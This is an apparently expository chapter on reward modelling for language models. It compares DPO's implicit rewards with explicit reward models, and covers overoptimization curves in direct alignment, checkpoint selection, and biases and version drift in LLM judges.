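*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first large public test to compare implicit and explicit rewards. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The researchers chose many pairs so that the better response had a checkable advantage, such as code without a bug. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

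For DPO models, the researchers compared log(π/π_ref) for the two responses, since neither β nor the prompt's offset affects which one scores higher.

The best explicit reward model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, one of the stronger DPO models, scored 76.1 despite being almost nine times as large. The two were about equally accurate on easy chat questions (96.9% and 97.5%), but on test sets from older preference datasets, ArmoRM got 74.3% right and the Tülu model only 52.8%. Some explicit reward models had an advantage on these sets because they had trained on data from the same collections, but Lambert and colleagues note that others that had not also did well.

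These scores depend on having the right reference policy. Developers don't always document which model they used as the reference, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) follows the convention of setting π_ref to 1 when the reference model is unavailable. The score is then the response's log-probability, which also reflects how common its wording is. Suppose training lowers the probability of a vague answer from 1% to 0.5% and raises that of a precise one from 0.01% to 0.05%. The log-ratios are −0.69 and 1.61, so the implicit reward ranks the precise answer higher, in line with what the policy learned. But the vague answer is still ten times as probable, so a score without the reference would rank it first.

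When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model for 14 models, average accuracy fell for all of them, by between 4.5 and 18 points. Some changes within categories were larger. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat gained 36 points on the ordinary chat questions and lost 30 on the hard ones. Using a similar but incorrect base model as the reference was no better, lowering accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

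### Prompts and length

RewardBench compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't test whether implicit rewards can be compared across prompts. Suppose two answers to one question have true rewards of 5 and 4, and two answers to another have rewards of 1 and 0. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50% and β = 0.5, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.28 and −0.72 for both questions. The four-point difference between the questions is lost because it is in the term β log Z(x), which the implicit reward leaves out.

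A frozen implicit reward can compare policies that answer the same prompts, since the missing term cancels. But a developer couldn't use it to discard every response below a fixed score, or to find the kinds of question a policy answers badly. Explicit reward models have no guaranteed zero point either, but their scores can be roughly comparable across prompts, as Llama 2's were. An optimal implicit reward can't reflect differences between prompts, because its definition removes them.

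Length causes a different problem. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, none of which can be positive. Without a reference policy, a 50-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token scores −50. A 200-token response with an average of −0.5 scores −100, even though its tokens are more probable on average.

Dividing by the reference policy's probability removes much of this penalty, but length can still matter. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 200-token response gains 4 and a 50-token response gains 1. Some researchers therefore divide the implicit reward by the number of tokens, as *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) does when it measures how accurately policies rank responses. This can reverse a ranking. A 200-token response with a total of 4 ranks above a 50-token response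 with a total of 3, but its average is lower, at 0.02 compared with 0.06. The averaged score is no longer the reward for which the policy is optimal, so researchers have to justify it by its accuracy rather than by DPO's algebra.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

RewardBench compared public models with different training histories. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, training both kinds of reward model from the same language models and preference data. They used three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, trained them on one preference dataset at a time, and tested them on that dataset and five others.

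On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The accuracy gap averaged about 3 percentage points and reached 7.

The datasets differed in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues tested each change separately with a 2-billion-parameter model. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts and had versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. The second test is closer to comparing policies, because the policies answer the same prompts differently.

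The researchers also used each reward model to choose new training pairs for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the policy trained with the explicit reward model won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, after a correction for length. The policy trained with the implicit reward won 11.1%, only slightly more than the 10.1% from ordinary DPO. A gap of a few points in the reward models' accuracy was therefore enough to affect the resulting policies.

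More recent models show a similar difference. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can follow a user's stated preferences, such as a request for a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project chose the better match in 62.7% of pairs, while the implicit reward of a DPO model with the same 8-billion-parameter base chose it in 55.4%. Both results are weak, and even the best of the 24 reward models in the study picked the right response out of four only 49.3% of the time.

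### Why the two kinds of reward model differ

The gap is surprising because an explicit and an implicit reward model can share the same network, data and loss. One possible explanation is that an implicit reward model has to generate good responses as well as recognize them, and generating is often harder.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this explanation doesn't work. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. With β = 1, raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion raises its implicit reward by about 1, but the policy will still almost never generate it.

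They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, even though it could not generate a single correct route.

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how the two models calculate the reward. An explicit reward model applies its final layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one usually affects the rewards of the others. An implicit reward is a sum over the specific tokens in the response. Raising the probability of one word can lower that of a synonym, because the probabilities of all possible next words add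 up to 1.

In a simplified example, a policy can answer "yes", "sure", "no" or "nope", each with a probability of 25%, and training teaches it that "yes" is better than "no". If the internal representations stay fixed, DPO raises the raw score (logit) of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount and leaves the other two alone. If both scores change by 1 point, the probabilities become 53% for "yes", 7% for "no" and 20% for each of the others. With β = 1, "sure" and "nope" both have an implicit reward of −0.24, so the policy hasn't learned that "sure" is better than "nope". An explicit reward model can learn this if its representation of "sure" is closer to "yes" than to "no".

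In a test with longer responses, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to favour four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When they rephrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' scores for the rephrased responses in the wrong direction.

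This was an extreme case, with only eight training responses. The researchers also trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on larger datasets. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Rephrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
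| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Compared with the explicit reward models, the implicit ones did worst when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. They did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, so explicit reward models don't have an advantage under every kind of shift. Razin and colleagues don't explain this reversal. They did rule out two other possible causes of the gap, since it didn't depend on whether the reward used the representations of intermediate tokens or included a reference policy.

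Changes in wording matter most when comparing policies, because two policies often answer the same question with similar ideas in different words. A frozen DPO policy may then give a higher reward to the answer whose phrasing is closer to its training data, even when both answers are equally good.

### Recovering a reward from a Q-function

So far we have treated a whole response as a single action. In a task with several steps, a policy's probabilities contain information about future rewards as well as the immediate one. In reinforcement learning, the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s before an action is chosen.

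The Bellman equation connects the two by splitting Q into the immediate reward and the value of the next state, s′. We can rearrange it to recover the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

The discount γ sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. The expectation averages over the states the action might lead to, so we also need to know the task's dynamics, meaning how likely each next state is.

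Suppose going left has a Q of 5 and leads to a state worth 4, while going right has a Q of 4 and ends the task. With no discount (γ = 1), the immediate rewards are 5 − 4 = 1 for left and 4 for right. With γ = 0.5, the reward for left is 5 − 2 = 3. It is also 3 if there is no discount but left reaches that state only half the time and otherwise ends the task. The Q-function is the same in all three cases, so we can't recover the reward from it alone.

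*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why text generation avoids both difficulties. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is always that text plus the token. RLHF typically uses no discount. Under these conditions, and with a fixed reference policy and β, each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function. Any language model's raw token scores are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward, although that reward may be erratic. This is the sequential version of the result that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

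Recovering a policy's implicit reward is harder when a user or software tool can respond partway through. The next state then depends on that response as well as the policy's own token, so the calculation requires a model of how the user or tool will respond.

### Why an advantage isn't a reward

Developers sometimes look at a DPO policy's log-ratio for each token to see which parts of a response were good. For the optimal policy, this quantity is

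β log [π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where the values include the future cost of the KL penalty. The right-hand side is an advantage: it measures how much an action improves on what the policy could already expect in that state.

Suppose a two-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end if it is correct. The value is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 after a promising first token. The log-ratio term for the first token is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, although its reward is 0. The term for the last token is 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, although its reward is 1. Anyone who read these terms as rewards would conclude that the first token earned most of the reward.

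Adding the terms gives 0.5, which is the total reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. The intermediate values cancel, and the starting value is the same for every response to the prompt, so advantages still rank complete responses to the same prompt correctly. They can be misleading for single tokens, or for incomplete responses to different prompts.

Advantages also don't transfer to new conditions as well as rewards do. If the developers change the length limit so that the policy can no longer finish the answer, the first token's reward is still 0, but its advantage changes because the expected future reward has changed. And in ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the best available action has an advantage of 0 in every state. A chess program that plays the best move gets the same advantage in a lost position as in a winning one, so average advantages can't be used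 to tell which of two such programs was in the better position.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The difference between a reward and an advantage is an example of potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function Φ of the state to the reward. With no discount, this change is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and adding it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When the whole response is one action, shaping shifts the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

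A useful distance between reward functions should therefore be unaffected by shaping. Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance in 2021, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is also unaffected by positive changes of scale. For single responses, we choose a set of prompts and responses, subtract each reward function's average for each prompt, and find the correlation ρ between the results. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. For longer tasks, calculating EPIC requires the discount factor but not the transition dynamics.

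In the earlier three-response example, with each response weighted equally, A's implicit reward is a distance of 0.06 from the fixed reward and B's is a distance of 0.44. These distances rank the two policies the same way the fixed reward does, but only because the calculation used the fixed reward. The distance between A's and B's implicit rewards is 0.38, which shows that the two differ but not which policy is better.

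Even a distance of zero doesn't mean two policies are equally good. Suppose another policy moves a tenth as far as A in the same direction, so that its implicit reward is A's multiplied by 0.1, plus a constant. EPIC gives a distance of zero between the two rewards, but the new policy's probabilities are about 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and its mean fixed reward is 0.53, versus 0.75 for A. EPIC ignores scale by design, but how far a policy has moved affects which responses it writes.

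The result also depends on the choice of responses. Two rewards can be very similar on the reference policy's typical responses but differ on the unusual ones that a heavily optimized policy produces. EPIC is best suited to checking whether two reward functions carry similar information about a particular set of responses. Comparing the policies themselves still requires scoring their responses.

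### Combining implicit rewards with an explicit target

PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing) combines the implicit rewards of several policies, using an explicit reward to set the weight of each. It aims to predict what reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward without running the training.

The method starts with policies that developers have trained from the same reference policy on different rewards. It then collects a small set of responses, scores them with the new target reward, and calculates each policy's log-ratio, log(π_k/π_ref), for the same responses. Subtracting the average for each prompt removes the terms that depend only on the prompt. A linear regression then finds the weights α_k with which the log-ratios, multiplied by β, best predict the target reward. The predicted policy is

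π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ∏ₖ [πₖ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]^αₖ

Normalizing over complete responses would take too much computation, so PoEM approximates this formula by applying it one token at a time.

With the fixed reward of 1, 0.5 and 0 as the target, the regression gives A a weight of 0.62 and B a weight of −0.10. The combined policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Its mean reward is 0.66, lower than A's 0.75, but its KL divergence is only 0.08. After subtracting the KL penalty, it scores 0.58, compared with 0.55 for A and 0.40 for B. No policy can score higher than 0.58 when β = 1. The fit is perfect because two policies are enough to reproduce any reward over these three responses, but they won't be enough for real language.

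Hamidieh and colleagues tested PoEM mostly on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, comparing its predictions with policies they trained on the target rewards. In one test, the target rewards combined correctness on mathematics problems with response length. PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy, and its average response length was within 15 tokens of theirs. The best single policy was off by as much as 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

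The method could also save computation when the target reward model is large. Using policies trained on five smaller reward models, PoEM predicted the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. Its prediction matched the trained policy's gain in reward and was closer to that policy than a second training run with the same reward was. It did less well with policies trained on reward models from other groups.

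For new rewards that aren't combinations of old ones, the researchers calculate a coverage score, which measures how much of the variation in the target reward the fitted log-ratios explain on responses left out of the regression. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference was. Of the 23 predictions with higher coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage. The cutoff was 0.3 for two groups of policies and the group median for a third, whose scores were all below 0.3. But for policies trained on a set of similar reward models, PoEM recovered more than half of the gain even though coverage was close to zero.

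Results were weaker for policies trained with DPO. For combined rewards, PoEM could match the trained policy's reward after the researchers adjusted the strength of the combination, but it often failed to match the distribution of responses. A team that has only DPO policies should therefore be careful about using PoEM to predict behaviour that the target reward doesn't measure.

The target reward also determines what counts as success. If it overrates long answers, an accurate PoEM prediction will reproduce the long answers that training would have produced. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the method may miss rare responses that exploit the reward, because these may not appear in the small set used to fit the weights. They haven't tested whether the method predicts such unintended effects.

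## Measuring overoptimization when there is no reward model

Gao and colleagues could measure overoptimization because both a proxy and a gold reward model scored every policy in their experiment. A DPO run has no proxy reward model, but its policy can still get worse with further training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines overoptimization in a way that covers both cases. A method overoptimizes when it moves the policy far from the reference policy, as measured by KL divergence, and the policy doesn't improve or gets worse.

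To apply this definition, researchers need the KL divergence and a measure of quality from outside the training run. It is broader than the RLHF definition, in which the policy exploits a proxy's mistakes. A DPO policy's quality might decline because the policy has learned its labellers' bad habits, memorized the training pairs, or shifted probability to responses that nobody compared. The quality curve falls in all three cases, so its shape doesn't identify the cause.

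### The 2024 summarization experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) plots such curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC trains on the same kind of pairs as the other two, but a pair stops affecting training once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by a set margin.

The researchers trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of β for each method and size, 63 combinations in all. Each run lasted one epoch (one pass through the data), and they also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints. They used win rate in place of the gold score. A version of GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order.

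For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty typically peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then declined as the divergence kept growing, so even one full pass through the data was too much training for them.

The smallest policies moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other methods at the same β, and the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size barely affected where the gold score peaked, but they had also found that larger proxies were more robust. The two results are compatible because enlarging a DPO policy also enlarges the network that supplies the implicit reward, whereas in RLHF a developer can enlarge the policy and keep the same proxy.

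Length was an obvious possible cause of the decline, since DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for long answers. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The curve changed but still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints of one run could easily be due to chance. The hump is convincing because it recurs across methods and model sizes. It also appeared in a smaller check that used DPO and SLiC to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's preference data.

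Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao et al.'s reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), to the win rates. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao et al.'s best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve of win rate against d, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

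The choice of formula matters when extrapolating. In the earlier example, the logarithmic curve peaked at about 1.8 when d ≈ 4.5. A quadratic with the same peak stays within about 0.1 of it from d = 3 to d = 6, a difference that noisy win rates could hide. But at d = 9, the logarithmic curve gives 1.1, while the quadratic gives approximately 0.

### Choosing a checkpoint from training statistics

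A DPO run produces several statistics with almost no extra computation, including the loss, the accuracy of the implicit reward on stored pairs, and its average margin between the two responses in each pair. If one of these tracked quality, a developer could use it to choose a checkpoint without a separate judge.

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models fitted the preference pairs better and also wrote better summaries. Among policies of the same size, accuracy didn't predict win rate. Training loss didn't predict it any better. Tang and colleagues had found a similarly weak relationship among their offline policies, so the result doesn't depend on one family of models.

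Early stopping on held-out loss, the usual defence against overfitting, doesn't solve the problem either. In the DPO runs in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), checkpoints with a higher held-out loss tended to have better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse policy. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between held-out loss and task performance in supervised training of software agents. Held-out loss was lowest near step 600 in three runs, but two of them did best on actual tasks at step 1,396. For its DPO runs, the paper chose checkpoints by task accuracy.

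The evidence is more mixed for the implicit reward of the preferred responses. This reward often falls during DPO training, which means that the preferred responses are becoming less likely. Rafailov and colleagues explain that some fall is normal because developers usually train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses first, so almost any later change lowers their average probability. In the summarization runs, the win rate improved as this reward fell, then declined as it fell further.

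*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), however, found the same statistic useful. For agents that call software tools, a positive reward for the preferred response was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than margin or accuracy, though this evidence comes from only 16 DPO configurations on one benchmark. The tasks may explain the difference. A policy can move away from the stored summary of a post to another that is just as good, because a post has many good summaries. But a tool call may have only one correct form, so a policy that makes it less likely will usually make more mistakes.

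Direct alignment removes the reward model from training, but for open-ended writing, a developer can't reliably find the peak from the training log. To choose a checkpoint, the developer has to generate new responses from each one and have people, a reward model or a language model judge them.

### One network as both proxy and policy

The implicit reward can't serve as the proxy score, because its average over a policy's own responses only measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Without a separate proxy score, there is no gap between proxy and gold scores to plot.

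In RLHF, the reward model's errors are separate from the policy's. The reward model may overrate a strange response that the policy never learns to write, and a developer can discover the error by scoring that response. Under DPO, overrating a response means giving it more probability relative to the reference policy, so errors in the implicit reward are also errors in the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the danger with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons: one rater prefers the first response to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. Nobody has judged the third. If the reference policy gives the first two responses equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability, however much it gives the third. A policy can therefore reach the minimum while almost always producing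 the third response. In the paper's example, this is taken to the limit, where the third response has a probability of 100%.

| | First response | Second response | Third response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Policy B | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 |

Suppose the third response is nonsense and a gold model scores the three responses 1, 1 and 0. Policy A then has a mean gold score of 1, and policy B has a mean gold score of 0.02. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two policies, and neither does any other statistic calculated from the two comparisons.

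An explicit reward model trained on these comparisons would also have no information about the third response, but it would still assign it a score that a developer could inspect before training the policy. If it scored all three responses equally, RLHF would leave the policy at the reference, because changing the probabilities would add a KL penalty without raising the reward. DPO's loss contains no term for the third response, so it doesn't prevent the drift.

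Real datasets leave far more undetermined, since they cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. To test whether training moves probability to responses outside the data, Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree in which they could calculate the probability of every path. They trained a policy on a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to some paths outside the data, and the probability of the paths in the data often fell. The DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs, as one would expect if many different policies minimize the same loss. A single comparison is an extreme case, though, and the experiment shows that this shift can happen, but not how much of the decline in the summarization runs came from it.

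The researchers also use the Q-function interpretation of a language model to suggest why a small β worsens overoptimization. The value of a partly written response is a kind of soft maximum over the values of all possible next tokens, including those the data never covered. Suppose the reference policy gives three next tokens equal probability. The model correctly values two of them at 0 but wrongly values the third at 3. The average is 1, while the soft maximum is about 1.4 with β = 3 and about 2.5 with β = 0.5, so lowering β gives the error more influence. This explanation fits the early peaks under weak penalties, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

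### Fitting a reward model afterwards

A team that has trained with DPO still has its preference data, so it can later fit an explicit reward model, freeze it and score every checkpoint. With this common score, the team can compare runs with different values of β, plot the score against KL divergence and look for a peak, none of which it could do with implicit rewards. No policy was trained against this reward model, so none has learned to exploit it directly.

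The policies weren't trained to maximize the fitted reward model, however. It would match a policy's implicit reward if the networks had unlimited capacity and the data covered everything, but the two can differ sharply when the policy's capacity is limited. In the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, where the policy had one adjustable number, a flexible reward model with enough comparisons would recover the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. DPO's implicit rewards were 1, −1 and 0, apart from a constant, so the second response would rank first under the fitted model but last under DPO's implicit rewards.

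A widening gap between the fitted reward model's score and a gold score means different things in PPO and DPO. If the gap widens during a PPO run against the fitted model, the policy is probably exploiting the model's errors. If it widens during a DPO run, which doesn't use that model, the policy has moved to responses that the model happens to overrate, perhaps because both learned the same errors from the same labels. For DPO, the gap measures how accurate the fitted model is on the policy's responses, which is worth knowing, but not how much the policy has exploited a proxy.

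A team could also fit many different reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar responses, especially when they began from language models pretrained with different random seeds. They tended to disagree more as policies moved further from the starting point. A peak that appears under one fitted reward model might therefore be missing under another. Fitting several reward models from different pretrained models would show how much the peak depends on this choice, and fitting them to comparisons that weren't used to train the policies would remove some of the shared errors.

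Another approach tries to recover the training reward from the finished policy. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trains a language model with RLHF on a known toxicity-related reward, then reconstructs that reward using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Because the original reward is known, the reconstruction can be checked against it. A DPO policy isn't trained on a separate reward, so there is no earlier reward to recover. The reward that makes it optimal is its implicit reward, and every policy is optimal under its own implicit reward.

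### Biases of language-model judges

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of fitting a reward model. A general language model hasn't learned from the policy's preference data in the way a fitted reward model has, and it can apply written criteria. Its biases matter to the extent that they affect some checkpoints more than others.

Response order is the easiest bias to control. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight judges from two model families. On a difficult test set, reversing the two responses changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, the newest MiniMax release they tested. If the order is random, each policy wins half of these comparisons on average. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the judge, a policy that wins 60% of the remaining comparisons would have a measured win rate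 of 0.853 × 60% + 0.147 × 50% ≈ 58.5%. The bias shrinks differences between policies but doesn't reverse them if it affects all policies equally.

Length bias is more serious here, because responses often become longer during DPO training. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, compares the preferences of twelve judges with those of people. On most criteria, more than half the judges favoured the longer response more often than people did. A judge with this bias would overrate late checkpoints and place the peak too late. Rafailov and colleagues still saw win rates fall, so length bias is unlikely to have produced their hump-shaped curves, although it could have hidden earlier peaks.

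Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and controlling for length barely changed the estimates. Llama 3 8B, however, underrated its own responses on faithfulness. *UDA* (2025) reports that, on one common benchmark, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the ratings other judges gave them. This bias should mostly cancel when all the policies are checkpoints of one model, but it could decide the ranking when they come from different families or when one of them learned from text generated by the judge's family.

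Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much. Yang and colleagues found that the errors in repeated verdicts from one model were highly correlated. With the smallest judge, a single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five was right 48.2%. Combining verdicts from different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

### Judges that change between versions

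A reward model with saved weights gives the same response the same score years later. Developers regularly replace language models, and replacing one used as a judge can change the results even when the policies' responses stay the same.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three updates to open models by having the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change. The new judge may be more lenient or strict throughout, rank the proposals differently, or stop telling them apart. The following invented scores show how each change would affect three checkpoints from one run.

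| Checkpoint | Old judge | More lenient | Different order | No distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Middle | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Late | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

The more lenient judge leaves the peak in the middle, and a developer can correct its scores by subtracting 0.5. The judge that orders the checkpoints differently moves the peak to the last one, so overoptimization seems to disappear. No adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new order, so the developer has to rescore everything.

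Zhang and Yang saw all three problems. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 made scores more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The updated Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific and sensible explanation for each one. When the researchers selected the top 30% of proposals, 37% of the selection changed after the Qwen update, 39% after a Gemma update and 59% after the Mistral update. Some of this turnover would have occurred without an update, because the judges sampled their answers with some randomness. The Mistral failure also depended on the wording of the prompt and on the task, since the new version could still distinguish good code from bad.

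Other studies also give little reason to expect judges to improve steadily from version to version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and found that all five changed the judge's severity, but not in a consistent direction. Agreement with human scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested judges of search results and found that some model families improved steadily across versions while others fluctuated.

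Developers of hosted models also withdraw them. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both the exact version of GPT-4 Turbo that Rafailov and colleagues used to judge summaries and GPT-4.1 nano, which Ackermann and colleagues had used in place of the Skywork gold model. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either among its upcoming shutdowns and had scheduled the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots for January 2027. A researcher who wants to add a new method to the 2024 curves will have to rescore the old summaries with another judge, which is possible only if someone saved the summaries.

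Open-weight judges avoid this problem because a researcher can freeze them, as with a reward model. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before adopting it. For a series of DPO checkpoints, it would make sense to include saved responses from both sides of the expected peak, since a judge can tell good responses from bad and still misplace where a policy begins to decline.

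### Keeping direct alignment methods closer to the reference

Later work has tried to prevent the decline instead of just detecting it. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) let β vary between pairs. For each pair, their method estimates how strongly the policy would favour the winner if training had used a slightly lower or higher β. This takes little compute because the method only combines the token scores of the current and reference policies. It lowers β for a pair if a lower value would separate the winner and the loser more clearly, and raises β if a higher value would.

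Nguyen and colleagues focus on the responses in the training pairs. Let h be the change in the winner's log-probability minus the change in the loser's. While h is small, DPO's loss is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term rewards the policy for widening the gap, and the squared term restrains it. If the current policy generated the pairs, the squared term would push it in the same direction as a KL penalty. In ordinary DPO, the pairs come from an older policy, so the squared term restrains the current policy only on old responses and has less and less effect on the responses it now generates.

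Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, as Ackermann and colleagues did when they retrained a reward model. They weight each pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the current policy is a fifth as likely as the reference policy to write the winner and a hundredth as likely to write the loser, the weight is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, and the pair has almost no effect. Very large weights would make training unstable, so they cap them. (The formula in the paper takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would set a minimum, but the text describes a maximum.) A cap of about 2.7 worked best in their tests.

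Because the stored responses usually become less likely as training proceeds, more pairs drop out over time and the policy stops moving. This works like early stopping, but without an evaluation set. In a summarization experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a very weak KL penalty, the weighted version of DPO settled at a KL of about 30 nats (a √KL of about 5.5), and its win rate did not decline. The win rates of most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell. One exception was χPO, which adds a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference.

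This experiment needed an explicit reward model to label the training pairs and calculate the win rates, so the results show how well each method learned that model's preferences. For dialogue, the researchers trained on Anthropic's preference data and used two judges, a trained reward model and GPT-4. The table gives win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Reward model | GPT-4 |
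|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with an added imitation loss | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| Importance-sampled DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

Both judges rank importance-sampled DPO first, about 3 points ahead of ordinary DPO, and their agreement is better evidence than either judge's ranking alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general chat benchmark, χPO did slightly better than importance sampling. GPT-4 was the judge there too, and the policies had trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings also come from GPT-4. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists "preference leakage" towards particular model families among the known biases of such judges, so these scores may partly reflect how well each policy learned GPT-4's preferences.

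DPO with a length penalty ranks second under the reward model and last under GPT-4, the largest disagreement between the two. GPT-4 may have scored good answers lower for being short, or the reward model may not have penalized the shorter answers for what they left out. The win rates are consistent with both explanations. To find out which is right, people would have to compare answers from this policy and ordinary DPO without knowing which policy produced each.

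## Estimating a new policy's value from logged data

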